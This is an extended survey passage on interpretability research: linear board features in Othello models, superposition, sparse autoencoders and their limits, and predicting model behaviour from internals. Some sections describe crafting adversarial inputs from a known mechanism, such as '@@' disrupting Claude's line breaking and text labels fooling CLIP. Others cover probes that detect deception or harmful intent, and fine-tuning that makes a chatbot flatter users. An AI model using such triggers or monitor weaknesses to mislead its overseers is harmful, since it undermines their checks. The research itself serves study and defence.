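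That reply could be used to defend the hypothesis against any counterexample. The 2023 paper includes an example from Wattenberg, in which a network that calculates gravity has a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear. Another could call it linear, arguing that the squared distance is the natural feature because the force depends on it. In Othello the new labels were simple, applied to every square of the board in the same way, and produced successful edits. Unless labels have to meet requirements like these, almost any representation could count as linear under some choice of labels.

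Nanda and colleagues say the result shows that the hypothesis "has real predictive power". It does for this model, but one small network trained on a game is limited evidence about language models.

### Whether other models do the same

Other Othello models give some support for linear features. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in a model with one layer and one attention head.

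In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. The researchers then looked for a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's. When they supplied matching positions from synthetic games, the aligned activations were 74% to 93% similar.

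This tested something different from Nanda's result, though it is sometimes described as a replication. Yuan and Søgaard compared activations between models and did not train new probes for "mine" and "theirs". Two models could have similar activations whether or not either stores the board linearly. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose illegal moves more than a quarter of the time on synthetic games. The high similarity is evidence that different architectures learn related representations, but it does little to show that they store the board linearly.

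### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one dimension. If a model placed the days of the week along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange both the days of the week and the months in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes a given number of days after Monday, much as small networks use rotations for addition modulo 113. A weighted sum can still recover each of the circle's two coordinates, so the finding mainly contradicts the idea that every feature has a single direction.

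The paper also reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifting a day towards the one before. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. When the researchers moved the activations halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of the hour barely changed. Moving them the same distance along a separate early–late direction, almost perpendicular to the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues don't dispute the circular arrangement, but they think it consists of seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between.

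Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a list of activations at each step, are a clearer exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), researchers trained such networks to memorise and repeat a sequence. They first hypothesised that the networks would store each token in its own linear subspace, meaning its own set of directions. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, instead stored the tokens in the same directions at different magnitudes, like the layers of an onion.

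Writing the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the number 372 works in a similar way. To recover the 7, a reader must first identify the 3 and subtract 300, which no fixed weighted sum can do. Larger networks, with 128 units or more, learned separate linear subspaces, although the researchers found that these were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. This result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks store every feature linearly, but leaves open the weaker form, that they usually do.

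### How the model works out the board

A linear representation of the board doesn't imply that the model computes it in an orderly way. Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the Othello model relies on a bag of heuristics, many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often correct, because the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But it can be wrong, because the move may have trapped discs in another direction, and other rules then have to correct the mistake.

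Singh and colleagues tested how well such rules describe the model by fitting a short decision tree to each unit's activations. In the sixth layer, the trees fitted 913 of 2,048 units well. For each of 48 squares outside the centre, they switched off the units that their rules linked to one way of making a move there legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where it was legal in that way, compared with 0.8% where it was legal for a different reason. The rules have the expected effect, but the model usually has other ways to find the move. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar that found circuits tracking flips across many moves, which don't fit the description of local rules.

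Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the model used more than one method to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board still worked in these positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the model was still using that representation.

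## Superposition and the promise of sparse autoencoders

Researchers studying the Othello model knew from the rules of the game which features to look for, and even then the first team tried the wrong labels. Nobody has a list of features to look for in a language model, and its individual units are little help because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

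### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to store three features. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). To recover each feature, the next layer takes the weighted sum for its direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of the three features.

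If the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The next layer still detects both features, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each of the three features independently appears in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. A network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would make mistakes on about a third of the inputs that contain any feature. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

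### What the toy models predicted

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on their sparsity, or how often they were absent. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

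The best arrangement of two features in one dimension can be calculated. Suppose both features matter equally, and each is present with probability p and, when present, has a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network could use the dimension for one feature and always output the average for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store the two in opposite directions, which causes errors only when both are present. The expected squared error is then p²/3. Superposition is better when p is below 4/7, so making features rarer should cause an abrupt switch. Elhage and colleagues made similar calculations for a range of sparsities and importances, and their trained networks also switched abruptly.

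Elhage and colleagues mostly used superposition to explain facts already known about real networks, not to predict new ones. For example, the later layers of a well-known image network have more units that respond to several unrelated features, which superposition could explain because features there are probably rarer. They thought superposition was likely to occur in real models but were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes from their toy models would.

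They also proposed ways to find the features, two of which relied on testable assumptions. One was to train networks without superposition, in the hope that each unit would then represent a single feature. They expected this to be achievable, but thought it would probably make the networks perform much worse. The other was to leave the network unchanged and learn a large dictionary of directions, so that any activation vector is the sum of a few of them. They described this as a fairly standard mathematical problem on a massive scale.

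Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the units still mixed features, for a reason the researchers had not foreseen. They explained it with an example of a single on–off unit and four equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the unit responds only to the first feature, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, so superposition can't be the only reason that units respond to unrelated things.

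### Learning the dictionary

Most of the later work has used sparse autoencoders to learn the dictionary. The first layer of an autoencoder converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, none of them negative. The second layer uses the strengths to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction of length 1, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

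‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Nobody has to supply labels.

The second term also makes the autoencoder's estimates of feature strength too low. If a feature is present with strength 1, an output of f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9. To avoid this shrinkage, a later design called TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

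Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 units in its feed-forward layer. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. One author rated how well a description fitted each feature or unit in a sample, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

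One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and a second model trained from different random weights had a very similar feature. The effect on predictions is especially good evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on what the model did with them. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently reached similar conclusions in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

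In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Setting this feature to ten times its usual maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code, and raising it made the model report an error in code that had none. The researchers had interpreted these features from inputs that activated them, then intervened on prompts that did not. The interventions therefore tested predictions about the direction in which the output would change, though on examples chosen for being clear.

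The dictionaries were far from complete. Their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active across a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

### A modest prediction and two ambitious ones

The modest prediction is that a sparse dictionary will contain some interpretable features, regardless of how many there are or what share of the model they explain. By 2024 researchers had confirmed this in both tiny and commercial models.

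Two more ambitious predictions often accompany this modest one. The first is that the learned features are the units the model computes with. The second is that they will work better than simpler tools for tasks such as detecting or changing a model's behaviour. Neither follows from the modest prediction. Text contains many recognisable topics and phrases, and a network's activations preserve many of them, so a method could sort the activations into interpretable groups that the model never uses.

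### Descriptions as predictions

To label a feature "Arabic script" is to predict that it will be active on Arabic text and inactive elsewhere. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used such predictions to score descriptions of 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a unit and wrote a description. It then used only the description to predict the unit's activation on each token of new text, and the score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real values. Only a little over 1,000 units had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

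The choice of test passages affects the score. Bills's team used random text and the passages that activated the unit most strongly. Bricken and colleagues point out that a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so this test mainly checks whether the description distinguishes strong activation from none, and can miss weak responses to many other things. They sampled from the whole range of activation instead, and their descriptions still predicted features better than units. They also tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to pick out the tokens that a feature or unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, compared with 50% for guessing.

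Jing Huang and colleagues set a stricter test in 2023. They checked whether a unit responded to everything its description covered and nothing else, and whether intervening on the unit had the effects the description implied. Even the descriptions that scored best under Bills's method had high error rates and little or no causal support.

Descriptions of dictionary features can be wrong in the same ways. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but responded to Italian concepts. Another, labelled as mentions of living rooms, responded to the English phrase but not to its French translation. As a detector of the phrase, it scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

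### Whether the features are the model's own

A simple control is to train an autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues did this by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. But in 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues used automatic scoring on larger networks with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. So a feature that is easy to describe doesn't necessarily reflect anything the model learned. Evidence from interventions is less vulnerable to this objection, because changing a feature in a random network wouldn't affect the later layers in a sensible way.

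If an autoencoder's dictionary lists the model's own units, training the autoencoder twice should give roughly the same list. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of roughly 131,000 features appeared in both runs. Researchers therefore can't treat any single dictionary as the definitive list. The result doesn't prove that the features are artificial, because each run might have found a different part of a longer true list. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

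Dictionary size also changes the features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, in a dictionary with 512 entries, and three in one with 4,096. They suspect that small dictionaries summarise clusters of finer features. If so, the right number of features may matter less than it seems.

The training objective gives a reason to expect mismatches between the autoencoder's features and the model's. Suppose a model stores "animal" and "dog" in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when a dog appears. Representing both separately adds a sparsity penalty of 2λ to the loss. A single direction halfway between them, with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. An autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by learning a merged feature that the model doesn't have.

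Researchers can check learned features directly on artificial data, because they know the true ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on data with nested features like these. The experiment was meant to map where correct recovery changes to merging, but neither happened in any run. The autoencoders reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but their learned directions were typically about 45 to 60 degrees from the nearest true ones, and they used about ten times too many features at once. The runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might work better.

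*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared four current designs on artificial data with 3,200 true features.

| Design | True features recovered, simplest setting | True features recovered, harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Three other designs | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the harder setting, almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The three weaker designs still explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. TopK's near-perfect result shows that recovery is possible under ideal conditions and that a better design can help a lot.

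Even a correct direction may have no effect when researchers intervene on it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that 9% of the features recovered by an excellent autoencoder had no causal effect, compared with up to 77% of those recovered by a degraded one. These percentages come from toy models and can't be applied directly to language models, whose true features nobody knows.

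### Whether they beat simpler tools

Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionary features to help with probing. They reasoned that if a concept corresponds to a few features, a probe that uses only those should need less data and be less likely to fit misleading patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations. They predicted an advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

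They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using the model Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers. In normal conditions and with scarce or unbalanced data, the researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each task, with and without dictionary probes among the options. On average, including dictionary probes did not improve the results on test data. In direct comparisons, dictionary probes also did no better than ordinary ones when examples were mislabelled, and they often did worse when the inputs changed.

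An early version of one experiment had looked more promising. Dictionary probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and letting them use every token raised this to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let both kinds of probe use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern and say they "really wanted SAEs to win".

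In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in out-of-distribution prompts. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations, has also been disappointing. Templeton and colleagues found that their features often worked where directions calculated from a few examples did not, but they left open whether this advantage would matter in practice. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared many ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

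These results are strong evidence against the prediction that the features would be more useful, and weaker evidence against the idea that they are the model's own. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of features might improve probes only slightly, since an ordinary probe can learn a direction from enough labelled examples. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

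### Discovery instead of detection

Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, which would also be useful in safety audits.

Templeton and colleagues use the Othello model to illustrate the advantage of not needing labels, since researchers using an autoencoder would not have had to assume that the labels were black and white. But this is an advantage only if the method finds the features, and the autoencoders Robert Aizi trained on an Othello model in 2024 found only 9 of the 180 expected board features.

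A better example is one of Bricken's three base64 features, which seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that often didn't match the labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. Researchers could also find the problem with an ordinary probe, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

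Peng's defence is reasonable, but it came after the negative results on detection and steering, so it was partly made to fit them. Researchers could test it on new cases by hiding unusual properties in several models and comparing how many of those properties investigators find with a dictionary and with simpler search methods.

### A scaling law from overlapping features

Superposition might also explain why larger models have a lower loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu and colleagues derive a law relating loss to width. The squared overlap between two random directions in an m-dimensional space averages 1/m. When a network of width m stores most features in superposition, overlap is a major source of error, so the part of the loss that depends on width should fall as 1/m, halving each time the width doubles.

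With little superposition, most of the error comes from features the network leaves out. The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. Liu and colleagues compared the two cases in toy models with 1,000 features, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. They also report that the losses of publicly available language models fall roughly as 1/m.

The law is roughly consistent with Chinchilla's. The number of parameters per layer grows as m². If engineers also increase the number of layers in proportion to m, the total N grows as m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^(−1/3). The refitted Chinchilla exponent is 0.348. If the number of layers stayed fixed, the theory would give an exponent of 1/2, so the agreement depends on how the number of layers grows with m.

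Liu and colleagues derived their exponent without fitting it to the loss curves, but the Chinchilla results were already public, and other theories can produce similar exponents. A more demanding test would be to predict how the slope of the loss curve will change with the amount of superposition, then vary that amount in language models of several widths.

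## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from a model's internals

Researchers mostly test circuits and features by changing something inside a network and checking the effect. People who rely on a model usually want to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers should also judge their understanding of a model by how well they can use it to predict the model's behaviour on such inputs.

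### Two rules for brackets

A string of brackets can contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets without being properly nested. The string `())(()` has three of each, but its third bracket has no opening bracket to match. In a properly nested string, the totals are equal and closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label such strings true or false. Every training string was either properly nested (true) or had unequal totals (false), so a model could get them all right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal totals but bad nesting, which the counting rule labels true and the nesting rule labels false.

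The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the new strings, 66 models gave the counting rule's answer every time, and 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. They called an attention head hierarchical if its attention when the model gave its answer cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Unlike counting brackets, checking nesting requires identifying violations, so they expected models with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

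Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer on most new strings. The method missed 32% of the models that gave the rule's answer on most new strings. Earlier work had shown that a network can check nesting with evenly spread attention, so some of the missed models may have had no attention pattern for it to find.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because many of these models followed the nesting rule anyway, including every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay. A fairer measure is the chance that the method ranks a random model that follows the nesting rule above a random one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives this score for models held out from the analysis.

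| Information used | Similar models already tested | No models with the same depth and weight decay tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already tested similar models could therefore predict better from the training settings than from the internals. The internals helped when the settings were new. General statistics, such as how much attention falls on the end of the string, did slightly better than hierarchical heads, even though they aren't based on nesting. But a classifier has to learn to use these statistics from models whose behaviour is already known, while the prediction from hierarchical heads follows from an argument about what the nesting rule requires.

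Li and colleagues ran a second test on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". The researchers predicted that a model would use the main auxiliary if one of its early attention heads attended strongly to that word in familiar sentences.

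Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly used the main auxiliary, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 45 of the models with the head mostly used the main auxiliary, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head is informative, but predictions based on it were right for only about 57 of the 79 models, while predicting the main auxiliary for every model would have been right for about 53.

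### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Most hierarchical heads in the bracket models were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attended to violations. Sign-matching heads attended to violations if the whole string had too many closing brackets, and to the other positions if it didn't. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

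Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected if those heads helped to apply it, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. The sign-matching heads had been working against the rule, even though they were just as strongly associated with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

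This reversal appears only when the heads are classified by what they did on the new strings. A forecaster would have to classify them by what they did on familiar strings, and under that classification, ablating the heads tended to make models with either type follow the nesting rule less. The two classifications differ because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. The evidence that predictive heads can suppress a rule is therefore weaker when the heads are classified as a forecaster would have to classify them.

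Spreading out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers on new strings a lot. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that models have backup circuits that work on familiar strings but fail on new ones. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point on either kind of sentence.

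Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 labelled new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that involves neither counting nor nesting. They can't have used this rule on the kind of strings they were trained on, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues think the rule came from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the models later learned to suppress, but only on strings of that kind.

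### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and chose tasks for which earlier research had identified a variable that the model computes on the way to its answer. They reasoned that if the model computes this variable correctly on a new input, its answer is probably right.

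For example, the model is given a text saying that Ann and Bob were working at a school and that Bob decided to give a book to someone. It has to output the name that appears only once. The variable is whether that name comes first or second. Their main method is counterfactual simulation.

1. Using familiar prompts, find the directions in the model's activations that carry the variable. Copying the activations along these directions from one prompt to another should change the answer in the way the variable implies.
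2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activations, r_new.
3. Take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, with activations r_old, and replace them with (I − QᵀQ) r_old + QᵀQ r_new. The rows of Q are the directions from step 1, so this changes only the part that carries the variable.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts and count how often the model gives the answer that the copied value implies.

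Suppose the familiar prompt is about Carl and Dana, and the right answer is Dana. Copying the value "first" from the prompt about Ann should change the answer to Carl. If the answer changes as expected in nine out of ten prompts, the score is 0.9. A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

Value probing, a method that takes less compute, generally did worse. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast.

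The other four tasks were judging whether a price lies between two limits, naming a city's country, answering MMLU questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues tested each task with two changes that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. The table gives one change per task and uses the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The first column of scores shows the best of several measures of the model's confidence in its own answer. The ordinary probe was trained on the activations at the prompt's last token.

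| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, replaced by Chinese ones | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Countries, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, with a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, with longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

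Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods and was the best method for eight of the ten changes. But the confidence score was clearly better with longer Harry Potter passages. On MMLU, simulation scored slightly higher than confidence when there was a misleading option but slightly lower on unchanged questions (0.79 against 0.81), and they conclude that causal methods did no better than confidence on this task. The only mechanism they could use there was the one for choosing among lettered options, which doesn't show whether the model knows any law or algebra.

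Simulation had the largest advantage over confidence when the model's accuracy fell most. In one version of the country task, all the examples in the prompt came from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and both simulation and confidence scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored 0.74 while simulation still scored 0.93.

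The researchers tested the method on held-out questions whose answers they knew, and they had picked changes that made the model less accurate. For names and prices, a few lines of code could find the right answer directly, so those tasks are useful for testing the method but not as applications. The method also requires many extra runs of the model for each question, and someone must first identify the mechanism.

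### Whether a useful signal has to be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. But Li and colleagues found useful signals in heads that didn't support the predicted behaviour.

Li's team compared many models. If training tends to produce two properties together, one can predict the other across models without causing it. Li and colleagues mention a similar case in genetics, where people with red hair respond differently to painkillers. Huang's team instead compared many inputs to one model, so a signal has to vary with whether the computation succeeded on each input. It therefore makes sense to read the signal from the computation itself.

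Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on causal features and on background features, which play no part in the known mechanism. Averaged over the ten changes, the causal features scored about 0.78 and the background features about 0.68. The causal features were clearly better for seven of the changes and about equal for two. When the researchers rephrased the name task, the background features scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.67. Causal features are therefore usually a better choice, but non-causal features can also be useful.

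Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but only weakly predicted whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

How much this matters depends on how the signal is used. Someone who only wants a list of models to test more carefully could use Li's heads, but strengthening a model's sign-matching heads to make it follow the nesting rule might have the opposite effect. A signal that accompanies a behaviour without causing it can also stop working without warning if developers change how they train their models, and probes meant to detect deception carry the same risk. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings may be an example, but it may also reflect the absence of one-layer models from that test. Those models are easy to classify because they never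 have hierarchical heads and never learn nesting.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use a hypothetical translation model to explain why new inputs are needed. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one unit makes the model choose masculine words. Researchers can't determine whether the unit represents "doctor" or "male" by experimenting on similar data, but they could by testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor.

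Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate the study of attention patterns as failing all three. Li's results suggest that the rating for prediction is too harsh, at least in small models.

### Failures built from a mechanism

If researchers know how a model does something, they should be able to construct an input that makes it fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this with Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it continues text with a fixed line width, where it has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit. This is hard for a language model because it receives text as tokens, without a count of the letters in each.

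Some attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Others, called boundary heads, compare this count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the end of the line is near. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. One boundary head can't show precisely how much space is left, because it may respond the same way with 5 characters left as with 17. After finding one, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be more.

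Gurnee and colleagues then found that, in other kinds of text, some counting heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. Programmers' tools use these characters to mark sections in a list of changes to a file, where it can make sense to start counting from the marker. So the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose while keeping the line the same length. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 79%.

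They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same passage to find out whether any odd pair would do this. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few disrupted this prediction substantially, and the paper lists seven, most of them common in code, including "@@", ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more, which supports the proposed mechanism.

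The "@@" failure is a good example of a prediction from a mechanism, because few people would otherwise have thought to try "@@". Its scope is narrow, though. The researchers found the other six pairs by searching, and tested all 180 in only one passage. However, "@@" also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same counting signal in models with public weights. Linear probes could read the position in the line from the activations of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. In the best layers of the strongest models, the probes explained about 80% to 87% of the variation in position, compared with 36% in GPT-2. GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, while Gemma 2 9B predicted 78%. The signal was strongest somewhere between the third layer and the eighteenth,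 later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

T-Tech didn't report inserting "@@" or changing the activations, so its results support the existence of a counting signal but not the prediction about failures. It also wrapped all its text at 150 characters, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had varied the width from 15 to 150. With a single width, the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to about the same total, so a probe can't show which of them a model represents.

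An earlier example comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that responded to a concept in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". If words and objects activate the same units, writing on an object could override its appearance. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

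Someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have guessed that result. Another example depended more on the model's internals. The researchers had found a unit that responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and when they drew dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

### Forecasting what training data will do

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used a model's internals to predict how further training would change it. Fine-tuning a chatbot on flawed data can change its character well beyond the topic of the data, for example by making it flatter users more. A developer would like to know about such changes before paying for the training.

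To find the direction for a trait, Chen and colleagues had a model answer questions when instructed to show the trait and then when instructed to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is the trait's persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, so the direction has a causal effect.

To assess a dataset, they compared its answers with the answers that the model itself would give to the same questions:

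forecast = average of [a(dataset's answer) − a(model's own answer)] · v

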